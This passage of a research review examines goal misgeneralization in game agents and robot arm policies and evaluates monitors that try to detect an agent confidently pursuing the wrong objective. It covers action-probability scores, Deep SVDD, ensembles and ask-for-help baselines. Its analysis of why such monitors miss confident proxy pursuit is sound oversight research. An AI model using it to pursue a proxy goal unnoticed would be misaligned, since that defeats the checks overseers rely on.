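A policy with one constant goal, π(a|s,g₀), can do exactly what an ordinary policy π(a|s) can do, because a constant input can't help distinguish situations. The agents in these experiments can therefore stand in for goal-conditioned agents with a single goal. A goal-novelty detector that doesn't flag their training episodes won't flag the test episodes either, because the goal is still g₀.

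However, goal-conditioned agents normally train on many goals, which changes what they can learn. Suppose the goal in half of CoinRun's training episodes had been a gem at the left end. Running right would have earned nothing in those episodes, so the network would have had to use its goal input. It might have learned where coins are, or only that "coin" means right and "gem" means left. Experiments with a single goal cannot show which of these it would have learned.

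The detector's reading also depends on how the designer encodes the goal. If the goal is a word, it stays the same when the coin moves. If it is the coin's position, as in the box-pushing task, moving the coin to the middle of the level produces a goal unlike any in training. The following table gives the expected reading in each test, with positions measured relative to the size of the level:

| Experiment | Goal as a word | Goal as a picture of the target | Goal as the target's position |
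|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | No alarm ("coin") | No alarm | Alarm |
| Maze I | No alarm ("cheese") | No alarm | Alarm |
| Maze II | No alarm ("line") | Alarm, if the picture shows the red line | No alarm |
| Keys and chests | No alarm ("open chests") | No alarm | No alarm |

One experiment comes close to testing the position column for Maze I. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt that task as a grid world in which the agent receives separate maps of the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The cheese map gives only the target's position, so it carries the same information as a goal input. When every training maze had the cheese in the top left corner, this map never changed during training, and the network never needed to use it. When the cheese later appeared elsewhere, the map showed its exact position, but the agents still competently pursued the corner. A novelty detector on the cheese map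 would have raised an alarm because the map was new, but a detector on a goal given as the word "cheese" would not have, because the word would have stayed the same.

### Whether training ever determined the goal

One could argue that the agents made no mistake. If the training data fit two objectives equally well, an agent that learns one of them has learned its task, even if the designer hoped for the other. This argument is most convincing for Maze II, where nothing in training separated "reach the line" from "reach the yellow object", and a designer who wanted yellow objects would have called the same behaviour a success. Langosco and colleagues count Maze II as misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. They also acknowledge that training left the link between states and reward underspecified in CoinRun and the mazes, which they write makes the failure unavoidable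 unless the training algorithm's biases happen to match the designer's intention.

Further experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the data left even more undetermined than whether agents would follow colour or shape. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. Their explanation is that a screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the agent receives red, green and blue as separate images, so it can learn to find the yellow line using only the red image or only the green one. An agent that relies on the red image can hardly see a green line, so it goes for the gem.

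They checked this on new agents with plain black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may also have affected its choices. All these agents differed only in their random seed. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A person listing the objectives an agent might have learned would probably include "line" and "yellow", but not "bright in the red image".

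The objection is right about the data in Maze II, but someone who asks for the line and gets the gem still doesn't have what they asked for, whoever is to blame. Shah and colleagues build this ambiguity into their account. They write that underspecified feedback, not incorrect feedback, causes goal misgeneralization.

The agents also behave as if the question were settled. Brown and Young found that their maze agents had stable preferences, which generally depended more on shape than on colour, the reverse of the result in Maze II. When an agent trained successively on two goals that shared a feature, swapping their order could significantly change its final preferences, so a designer could not have predicted those preferences from the last training task alone.

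Biases of this kind can be strong enough for researchers to exploit. For their version of Maze II, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese that lay on a dish, then separated the two. To make the failure clearer, they gave the agent six identical maps of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. The extra maps encouraged it to learn to look for the dish, though they added no information about which object earned the reward.

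In other cases the training data did contain the information needed to distinguish the intended goal from the learned one. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. An apple gave a reward of 1, a monster's attack gave −1, and a shield gave nothing but could destroy a monster. One group trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and collecting shields was good enough. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though they had been rewarded in training for apples and never for shields.

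The same holds for keys and chests. Picking up a key earned zero reward in training, so a reward function that rewards keys is inconsistent with the recorded rewards. The agent hoarded keys anyway, because collecting them had led to rewards from chests. A monitor that considered only reward functions consistent with the recorded rewards would therefore exclude the objective that best describes the agent's behavior. Opening chests might be the best action under all the remaining functions, in which case the monitor would detect no disagreement while the agent kept collecting keys.

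## How an agent that is told its goal can still pursue a proxy

Training on several goals gives an agent a reason to use its goal input only if the agent can't already tell the goal from what it sees. Suppose a robot trains in two scenes, each containing a red object and a blue one. The command is always "red" in scene A and always "blue" in scene B. Later, someone gives the command "blue" in scene A, and the robot fetches the red object. As with the cup in the study, the command and the scene are each familiar, and only their combination is new.

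An agent that receives its goal can still pursue a proxy in three ways. It can ignore the goal input because the scene was enough to predict the goal in training. It can use the input but link it to something that accompanied the target in training, such as a place or a colour. Or it can work towards the right goal while also pursuing something that used to be only a means to it.

Ignoring the command and linking it to a place look the same in training. Suppose the red object lies on the left in scene A and the blue one lies on the right in scene B, with the other object in the middle each time. Three rules then fit all the training data:

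| Rule | Scene A, "red" | Scene B, "blue" | Scene A, "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the object of the colour named | Red, on the left | Blue, on the right | Blue, in the middle |
| Ignore the command and fetch the scene's usual object | Red, on the left | Blue, on the right | Red, on the left |
| Go left for "red" and right for "blue" | Red, on the left | Blue, on the right | Nothing, on the right |

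Most measurements of this problem come from vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. These models learned by copying demonstrations, so correct demonstrations replace the correct reward in the definition of goal misgeneralization. Applying the results to agents trained by reward is an inference.

### When the scene already predicts the command

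Let H(g|s) be the uncertainty about the goal g that remains once the state s is known. If this uncertainty is zero in training, then g is a function of s, written g = f(s). For any policy π(a|s,g) that uses the goal, the policy π(a|s,f(s)) needs only the state and takes the same actions in every training situation, so both get the same training loss or reward.

For a policy that copies demonstrations, the advantage of using the goal also has an upper limit when H(g|s) is above zero. The lowest average loss (in bits per action) is H(a|s,g) for a policy that uses the goal and H(a|s) for one that doesn't. The difference is

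H(a|s) − H(a|s,g) = I(a;g|s) ≤ H(g|s)

If 1% of the commands in each scene are exceptions, H(g|s) at the start of an episode is only about 0.08 bits, compared with one bit if both commands are equally common. This entropy also falls during an episode. Once the arm is halfway to the red object, its position reveals the command, so even with balanced commands, the policy may depend on the goal only for the first few steps.

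Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how well three models did without any instruction. They used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | With instructions | Without instructions | Without instructions, one scene for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
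| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 |

The last column covers ten tasks that share one scene, so the scene doesn't reveal the task. A policy that did the same task every time would succeed in 10% of attempts, about the rate OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 achieved.

Fang and colleagues then kept the scenes and changed the commands. OpenVLA-OFT completed the commanded task in 0.4% of attempts and the scene's original task in 78.6%. However, some commands named objects that did not appear in fine-tuning (the final stage of training, here on LIBERO), so a goal-novelty detector might have flagged those commands.

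Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a closer match to the two-scene example in *LIBERO-Plus*. When they changed the command to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings they examined, the arm fetched the original object. In one, it was told to put the butter in the basket but took the alphabet soup instead. Fetching butter was one of the original tasks, so the command was familiar. These recordings are illustrations and don't show how often this happens with familiar commands alone.

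A network may still encode a command that it doesn't act on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a simple classifier that identified the type of command from the networks' internal activity with over 99% accuracy, even though the commands had little effect on behaviour. A monitor that checked only whether the network encoded the command would therefore detect no problem.

Models of this kind sometimes follow commands. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes, changing the instruction to name a different visible object. The arm lifted the newly named object in 53% of the scenes, compared with 48% for the original object under the original instruction. So π0.5 could choose between visible objects, but when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the arm still reached for some object in 99% of the scenes.

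Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest why a network might rely on the scene rather than the command when both give equal training loss, although their agents had no goal input. Agents trained on two goals in turn valued the second goal's new feature much less if the goals shared another feature. Brown and Young relate this to gradient starvation, in which a network learns little about other features because the ones it already uses leave little error to learn from. A scene that predicts the command could similarly reduce how much a network learns about the command.

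### The two-scene example on a real robot

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, ran almost the same experiment with camera views as the scenes. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations with a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table. Every demonstration filmed by the left camera came with the command to put the tissue bag on the plate, and every one filmed by the right camera with the command for the snack bag. They then swapped the pairings and ran ten trials of each.

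People who watched the recordings scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the command, even unsuccessfully. The average score was 0.6, and the success rate was 20%. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The average score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%, so the arm was trying to follow the command even in the trials it still failed. The trials were few and involved one robot, but both commands and both views were familiar, so an unfamiliar goal or view can't explain the wrong choices.

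The same remedy in the two-scene example would be to add a green object to each scene and make "green" half of the commands there. At the start of an episode, H(g|s) then rises from zero to one bit, and a policy that ignores the command fetches the wrong object at least half the time. But the policy could still fit the training data without learning what "blue" means. It could fetch the green object when the command is "green" and the scene's usual object otherwise. This rule is correct in every training episode but wrong for "blue" in scene A. The real robot's training data were also consistent with this rule, though the robot evidently did not learn it.

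More varied training data can also make the problem worse. Xing and colleagues tested a smaller model, MiniVLA, in simulation. They increased the number of camera views in the training data from two to ten by giving each task its own view. The view then identified the task, and success dropped to zero when the pairings of view and task were swapped.

### When a command stands for a place

A policy can also use the command and still go to the wrong object. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues left the instruction unchanged and altered the scene. In one task, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they moved the target far enough, the arm went to the target's old position. The success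 rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4.

These tests can't show whether the arm went to the old place because of the scene or because of the instruction, since both pointed there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, 2026) separated the two explanations by keeping a scene, requesting another object in it, and recording where the gripper first closed (last column of the table of rules). OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place of the scene's original target, so they were ignoring the command. π0 and π0-FAST went to the place where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was now elsewhere, and π0.5 did so in most episodes. These three models were using the command to select a place rather than to find the object.

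This seems to conflict with the results of Fang and colleagues, in which π0.5 completed the scene's original task in 60.9% of attempts. The choice of commands may explain the difference. The model has no remembered place for a command it never saw in fine-tuning, so the scene may determine its behavior instead. If so, the same model can ignore one command and link another to a place.

The network of π0.5 even contained the information it needed. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the part of the network that processes its name gave more weight to the image region where the object now was. The arm still usually went to the old place. They therefore blocked two pathways by which an instruction can affect movement in π0.5:

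- In one pathway, the instruction changes how the network processes the image, and the processed image guides the arm. Without any blocking, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking this pathway reduced the number to 0.
- In the other pathway, the instruction affects the movement directly. Blocking it raised the number to 64 and nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the old place.

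With the direct pathway blocked, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. Both pathways lead to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests can't show that one of them is wrong. Zhang and colleagues used this result to build a correction that strengthens the pathway through the image and cancels the direct one. The correction raised the success rate with moved targets from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, so the arm already had the skill for many of the tasks it had been failing.

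### Wrong target or plain failure

To tell skilful pursuit of the wrong object from capability failure, researchers need a second count, of how often the robot completes the task that nobody requested. With the changed commands in the study by Fang and colleagues, the average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Commanded task | Scene's original task | Neither (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
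| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 | 21.0 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 | 25.9 |

The last column is a minimum because a robot might complete both tasks in one episode. By this count, π0 completed neither task in nearly half or more of its attempts, whereas OpenVLA-OFT usually completed the wrong task.

The stricter definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be capable of the intended task. On one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the scene's original task required. π0.5's success on the commanded task rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the object had been diverting the arm from tasks the model could do. OpenVLA-OFT's success rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, so many of its failures may not meet the stricter definition.

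An arm that completes the original task may be replaying a memorised movement rather than pursuing an object. Changing the arm's starting pose tests this, because a replayed movement would then miss. When Fei and colleagues did this with the instructions unchanged, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, which suggests that it relied heavily on memorised movements. Newer models do much better, and the best model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 96.2% of tests with changed starting poses. If such a model links a command to the wrong object, an unusual starting pose is less likely to stop it from reaching that object.

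The same model scored 91.2% on reworded instructions, but this is weak evidence that it uses them. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the target, so it wouldn't lower the score of a model that ignores instructions.

### When a means acquires a value of its own

An agent may understand the command and still pursue something that was only a step towards the goal in training, as the agents that hoarded keys did. Training on varied goals doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a household robot learns from rewards to fetch cups, plates and bowls that are always in a closed cupboard. Opening the cupboard raises the expected return V(s,g) for every goal g, so a network that estimates V can give an open cupboard a high value without using g. If someone then requests a cup that is already on the table, the robot may open the cupboard first. A robot that learned by copying might do the same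 out of habit, without estimating value.

There is little evidence of this in agents with varied goals. The agents that hoarded keys had only one task. The robot studies record which object the gripper touched or closed on, or whether the robot completed the task, so a robot that opened the cupboard and then fetched the cup would count as a success.

Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then another. In tests on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second didn't have them. So an objective can survive after training stops rewarding it. But the first object had earned reward directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents keep valuing something that was only a means to a rewarded goal.

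### What hindsight relabelling can separate

Hindsight relabelling changes which goals occur with which states. After an attempt at goal g, the training program finds a goal g′ satisfied by a state the agent reached. It then stores the attempt again with g′ in place of g and recalculates the reward under r_g′.

Early in training, the robot in the two-scene example might be told "red" in scene A and pick up the blue object by mistake. Relabelling turns this failure into a success for "blue" in scene A, a combination that the commands never supplied. If one in ten stored episodes from scene A has the goal "blue", the uncertainty about the goal at the start of an episode there rises from zero to about 0.47 bits, and a robot that ignores the goal now does worse in training than one that uses it.

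Relabelling depends on the agent making mistakes. A robot that always picks up the red object in scene A produces no attempts that can be relabelled as "blue", and neither does a set of expert demonstrations. Relabelling also doesn't make goals independent of states, because where the agent ends up depends on where it started. For example, a box pushed a short way lands near its starting point, so nearby goals remain more common than distant ones.

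Correlations can also return when the goal isn't a simple position. If goals are instructions, a person or program has to find g′ by describing the state in words, and several descriptions may be true. When the CoinRun agent touches the coin beside the wall, it has reached both the coin and the wall. Relabelling the episode as "coin" doesn't settle which one the word refers to, because the two occurred together in every such state. Relabelling can supply new combinations of goals and starting states, but it can't separate features that always occur together.

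Relabelling can also cause problems when the goal is a learned encoding, a list of numbers that a network computes from an image of the desired result. An image from later in the same episode shows the same room, so every relabelled goal from scene A contains information about scene A. The policy never receives that goal in scene B, so it may learn to rely on the background. The encoding might also mainly record that the gripper is on the left, with little information about the colour of the object it holds. These points follow from how relabelling works. The robot experiments don't test them, because their models learned from demonstrations that already had commands.

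Editing the images is an alternative when the robot makes no useful mistakes. In another experiment, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations in which a banana always appeared with one background and camera view and a watermelon with another. They then cut the objects out of the recorded images, pasted each into the other's scene and trained on the edited images. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulated version with other objects. Editing the images doesn't change the arm's recorded movements, so the method works only if the movement that picked up the original object also suits the new one.

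## Signals from states, action probabilities and elapsed time

Better training data can make an agent less likely to learn a proxy, but an agent already in use may still need a detector. The goal input looks normal during goal misgeneralization, so the detector has to use something else, such as the state, the policy's action probabilities or the time elapsed in the attempt. Researchers have tested all three in CoinRun, with agents that received no goal input. For a goal-conditioned agent, π(a|s,g) would replace π(a|s) in the formulas below, but any claim about how well the signals would then work is an inference.

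### Indecision about the next action

A policy network gives each action a a raw score called a logit, z_a, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The simplest signal is the maximum action probability, the largest value of π(a|s) in the current state. When it is low, no action stands out, so the monitor raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold. Another signal is the entropy of the action probabilities,

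H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. If the policy gives 0.97 to running right and 0.03 to jumping, the maximum probability is 0.97 and the entropy is 0.19 bits. With an even split, they are 0.5 and 1 bit. A monitor can also use the largest logit, which keeps some information that the probabilities lose. Logits of 6 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −2 (about 0.98 and 0.02), but the largest logit is 6 in one case and 2 in the other.

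Signals from action probabilities measure indecision between actions, and an agent can be decisive about the wrong objective. An agent that has learned to run right may assign a probability of 0.97 to running right whether the ground ahead is empty or has a coin on it. An agent can also be undecided when nothing is wrong. If two buttons have the same effect, a policy may split its probability evenly between them, which raises the entropy to 1 bit.

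An ensemble can separate harmless indecision from a lack of training data. Let π₁ to π_N be the policies in the ensemble, and let π̄ be their average. One common measure of their spread is

Spread(s) = H(π̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(πᵢ)

where H is the entropy of each set of action probabilities in state s. If two policies both split their probability evenly between the same two buttons, their average does too, and the spread is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one policy is certain of the left button and the other is certain of the right, the spread is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. But policies that have all learned to run right agree as they pass the coin, so their spread is low there too.

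### Distance from typical observations

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures state novelty and needs no action probabilities. It trains a network φ with weights W to place all the training observations x₁ to x_n close to a fixed point c. In its basic form, training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ;W) − c‖² + (λ/2) ‖W‖²

The main term is the average squared distance from the centre c. The other term penalises large weights, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. For a new observation x, the score is its distance from the centre:

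d(x) = ‖φ(x;W) − c‖

If 99% of ordinary observations lie within 0.2 of the centre, a designer might set the threshold at 0.2. An observation at a distance of 0.9 would then raise an alarm.

A network that mapped every input to c would make the main term zero, but it would also score every new observation zero. Designers therefore fix c before training and restrict the network so that it can't easily produce a constant output.

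Those precautions don't ensure that the score responds to a misplaced coin. Suppose two networks both place every CoinRun training image at the same distance from c, but only one responds to coins away from the wall. The training images never show a coin away from the wall, so the main term is the same for both networks. The detector, like an agent choosing between "coin" and "wall", has no training data that shows which difference matters.

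The observation x can be the screen image or the policy's internal features, usually taken from the last layer before the logits. The image includes much that is irrelevant to the task. The features contain only what the policy computes from the image, so a detector that uses them can't respond to anything the policy has discarded.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, compared these signals on an agent known to misgeneralize. They trained the agent on ordinary CoinRun levels using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). As a substitute for a human supervisor, they trained an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They ran the test on levels generated from 1,000 random seeds.

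At each step of a test level, the agent either followed its own policy or asked the expert to choose the action for that step. The ask-for-help percentage was the percentage of steps in a run on which the agent asked. Each run earned a reward of 10 if the agent got the coin and 0 otherwise. Trinh and colleagues did not assign a value to the expert's time, because that value depends on the application. They varied the threshold and compared the average reward at each ask-for-help percentage.

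Five action-based scores were tested: the maximum probability, the largest logit, the probability of the action the agent chose, the logit of that action, and the entropy. The thresholds came from the training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of maximum probability, for example, the agent asked for help whenever its current maximum was lower than 80% of those recorded in training.

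With the threshold at the p-th percentile, the agent's ask-for-help percentage on the test levels was very close to p. Moving the coin therefore barely changed how often the agent was undecided by these measures, although the expert's actions also affected which states the agent reached. This result was measured, unlike the constant alarm rate of a goal-novelty detector, which was deduced.

All five scores raised the average reward above the unaided agent's, with no significant difference between them. But when Trinh and colleagues examined the runs, they found that the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

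They interpret this as the agent becoming uncertain when there was no coin at the wall and the level did not end. A simple explanation is that the agent never had to choose an action at a wall without a coin during training. It had plenty of practice at running right in the middle of the level, and a coin in its path there did not make it hesitate.

### A random request as the benchmark

An increase in reward doesn't show that an alarm came at the right time, because the expert's actions help whenever they come. To check this, Trinh and colleagues added a random baseline, in which the agent asked with the same fixed probability on every step. The results, with every method compared at equal ask-for-help percentages, were:

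| Method | Input | Compared with the random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Five action scores | Action probabilities or logits | Significantly worse |
| Deep SVDD | Screen image | About equal |
| Deep SVDD | The agent's features | About equal |
| Policy trained on the test levels to decide when to ask | Screen image | Far better |
| Policy trained on the test levels to decide when to ask | The agent's features | Far better |

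Random requests probably did well because they came throughout the level. Suppose the expert can get the coin by controlling any one of the five steps before the agent reaches it. An agent that asks at random on 30% of steps then gets help in time with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An agent that asks equally often, but mostly at the wall, has a much lower chance.

Deep SVDD did slightly better than the action scores with images and more clearly better with features. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin has little effect on an image score because it covers very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a coin five pixels across would cover at most 0.6% of the area. With features, Deep SVDD requested help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the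 coin in the middle. Like random requests, the score may have done well by spreading help across the level.

### Whether the agent's features omit the coin

The policies in the last two rows of the table learned on the test levels. At each step, they chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Trinh and colleagues call them "skylines" because they show how well a method could do with information that a designer wouldn't normally have. Both did much better than every practical method, and even better than the expert acting alone.

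The policies learned different rules for when to ask for help. The policy that received images asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% with it absent. The policy that received the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins in the test levels lay on ledges, so this was a good rule even for a policy that had no information about the coin.

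Trinh and colleagues infer from this that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. PPO could plausibly produce such features because going to the wall always led to the coin in training, so an agent that could recognise walls and obstacles would have earned no more reward by also recognising coins.

If the inference is right, it explains why both the action scores and Deep SVDD with features missed the coin. The agent computes its action probabilities from its features, so if the features contain no information about the coin, neither does any score computed from them. Scores computed from the goal have the same limit. The detector would need the image or another source of information about the level. An alarm at the wall can still work, because standing at a wall while the level continues is unusual even for an agent that cannot tell whether a coin is there.

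The evidence for the inference is indirect, though. The policy that received features learned to earn reward, so if asking near ledges worked well enough, it might never have learned to use coin information in those features. A network can hold information that it barely acts on, as the robot models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* do. Training a simple classifier to detect whether the coin is present from the CoinRun agent's features would test the inference more directly.

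The percentages don't show whether the features contain information about the coin either. The policy with features asked about half as often when the coin was present, but this could happen without any coin information if the places where the coin was present differed in other ways. Among other CoinRun agents, those of Langosco and colleagues seemed to respond to the coin a little, while those of Shah and colleagues did not, so the amount of information about the coin may depend on the network and the training run.

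Images contain the information, since the policy that received them asked only when the coin was present. But that policy had earned rewards on levels with moved coins, so it could learn which part of the image mattered. Deep SVDD had only ordinary images, and its objective gives a coin no more importance than a patch of background.

### When the mentor keeps control

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, whose paper was still under submission. The follow-up uses the same game, but after a request the expert, now called a mentor, keeps control for the rest of the episode. This suits applications where a mistake would be serious and a supervisor should take over as soon as there is substantial doubt.

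The follow-up also uses the word "random" for a different rule. In 2024, the random baseline could ask on any step. In 2026, the random baseline decides once, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. The rule that can ask on any step returns under the name "Heuristic":

| | Trinh and colleagues, 2024 | Czempin and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chance of asking on every step | Called "random" | Called "Heuristic" |
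| Fixed chance of asking at the start of a level | Not included | Called "random" |
| Length of help | One step | Rest of the episode |
| Best practical methods | Random requests on every step, Deep SVDD | Random requests on every step, maximum probability |
| Ensemble | Not included | No better than asking at the start of a level |

The random requests made at the start of levels form a straight line in Plaut's plot of average return against how often the agent asks. If the agent hands over a share p of levels, its average return is

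R(p) = (1 − p) R_alone + p R_mentor

A useful signal has to lie above this line, which shows how much the mentor helps without any information about when help is needed. Maximum probability and the per-step heuristic did best. The ensemble and Deep SVDD, with either images or features, did not beat the line. Plaut suggests that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may fail here because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they usually have to detect.

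In both studies, a fixed chance of asking on every step was hard to beat. The results seem to conflict on maximum probability, which did significantly worse than that rule in 2024 but was one of the two best methods in 2026. The change in the length of help may explain this. Suppose the agent asks only at the wall. When help lasts a single step, the expert moves the agent one step back towards the coin. The agent then becomes decisive again and runs to the right, so it may go back and forth beside the wall. A mentor who keeps control can walk all the way back to the coin. The same late request would therefore be much more useful in the follow-up, even if the method were no better at detecting the coin. Plaut does not report where in the level the 2026 requests came, so this explanation is a guess.

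The possible gain was also small. Average returns in Plaut's plot lie roughly between 8.2 and 9.6. If a coin is worth 10, as in the earlier study, the agent without help still collects it in about four levels out of five, probably because the coin often lies in its path. Even the best method could then add only about 14 coins per 100 levels.

### Why elapsed time works in CoinRun

A rule that asks with a fixed chance on every step contains no information about the image or the actions, but it is more likely to ask in a long episode. If the chance on each step is q, the probability of at least one request in n steps is

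P(request within n steps) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An agent that gets the coin finishes early. One that misses it usually stays in the level longer, so it has more chances to ask.

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 levels. In 800 of them, it gets the coin on step 60. In the other 200, it passes the coin on step 30, reaches the wall on step 60 and stays there until time runs out on step 600. With q = 0.5%, the probability of a request is 26% in a successful level and 95% in a failed one. The expected number of requests is:

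| Rule | Failed levels with a request (of 200) | Successful levels with a request (of 800) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance on every step | 190 | 208 | 398 |
| 39.8% chance at the start of each level | 80 | 318 | 398 |
| Always ask on step 61 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The per-step rule catches more than twice as many failures as the rule that decides at the start, with the same number of requests. A fixed deadline does even better in this example, because all the successful levels end before it. Real levels differ in length, so some successful runs would also miss the deadline. The designer could record how long successful runs take in training and set the deadline at, say, the 95th percentile. Plaut's plot doesn't include a fixed deadline, so we don't know how one would compare with the per-step rule in CoinRun.

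The advantage depends on help still being useful after the agent has pursued the proxy. In the 200 failed levels, about 28 of the 190 requests come by step 30, before the agent passes the coin, and about 52 come by step 60. The other 138 come when the agent is already at the wall. These later requests count as successes only if the mentor can go back for the coin.

Plaut gives this as the main limit of the heuristic, which works only because reaching the wall in CoinRun does no harm. Plaut proposes a version of the game in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. If the agent in the example above died at the wall on step 60, every failed level would end as early as a successful one. The per-step rule would then make a request in 26% of both failed and successful levels, which is no better than choosing levels at random, and a deadline on step 61 would catch none of the failed levels.

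Maximum probability would have the same problem if it triggered requests mainly at the wall. An alarm for harmful proxies has to respond before the agent achieves them. In the CoinRun experiments, only the policies trained on the test levels clearly responded that early.

### The same signals across 19 environments

A rule for when to ask for help can do well in a single game by accident. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods across 19 environments, and trained or selected more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask. Three environments were grid worlds, 11 were Procgen games, and five were tasks for a simulated robot arm. As in the CoinRun study of 2024, an agent could ask for help on one step and take control back on the next. The benchmark appeared in a journal as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where YRC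 stands for "yield and request control".

This benchmark does set a price on help. On each step when the expert acts, the score is

r_t(α) = R(s_t,a_t) − α R̄

where R(s_t,a_t) is the ordinary reward and R̄ is the expert's average reward per step. The factor α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 in an average episode of 100 steps, so that R̄ = 0.1. With α = 0.5, each step of help costs 0.05, and an agent that earns 10 with 40 steps of help gets a score of 8. With α = 1, an expert who plays the whole of an average episode earns a score of zero. Danesh and colleagues calculated the average score for several values of α and used the area under the resulting curve to compare methods.

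They also had to choose the thresholds without access to the test environment or the expert, so they staged a rehearsal in the training environment. The trained agent played the expert, and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, played the agent that needs help. They chose the threshold that gave the best result in the rehearsal. A method that used such a rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

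No method did well everywhere, and none came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Making requests at random, with the per-step probability chosen in the rehearsal, beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Methods based on action probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, most clearly in the Procgen games and the robot tasks.

Danesh and colleagues then replaced one part of each method at a time to find the weak point. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions improved results only slightly in most environments, though CoinRun was one of the exceptions. Replacing the threshold rule with a policy trained on the test environment improved results greatly in ten of the 19 environments. They conclude that most methods do badly because they reduce the situation to a single number and compare it with a threshold,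 which cannot express a more complicated rule for when to ask.

The rule's inputs also mattered. Policies trained on the test environments performed better in 15 of the 19 when given the raw observation as well, rather than only the agent's internal features or its action probabilities. An agent trained to act alone therefore doesn't necessarily develop features that show when it needs help, which extends the earlier CoinRun result to a wider range of tasks. These policies had learned from the test environment, so the result doesn't show that a novelty detector would also benefit from raw observations.

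The benchmark provides less evidence about goal misgeneralization than its size suggests. Its CoinRun test makes the levels harder but does not move the coin away from the wall, and one of its grid worlds changes the size of the maze. An agent may fail these tests because it lacks the skill, in which case its action probabilities can give a useful warning. In the moved-coin test, the agent had the skill to reach the wall and was decisive on the way there. The success of action-based signals on harder levels therefore doesn't show that they would catch a confident agent with the wrong objective.

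The five robot tasks involve language instructions, so they are closer to the goal-conditioned case. In one, the robot builds a pyramid of blocks, and the test changes the blocks' colours. If the instructions name those colours, the goal input may change along with the scene, so a goal-novelty detector could also respond.

### Monitors that check progress

For robots, elapsed time can be part of a more informative check on task progress. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) pairs a progress check with a check for erratic behaviour. This is relevant to goal misgeneralization because a robot that competently pursues the wrong object moves smoothly and consistently, so a check for erratic behaviour would miss it.

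Applied to failures of a household robot, the checks would be expected to respond as follows:

| Behaviour | Check for erratic movement | Check on progress |
|---|---|---|
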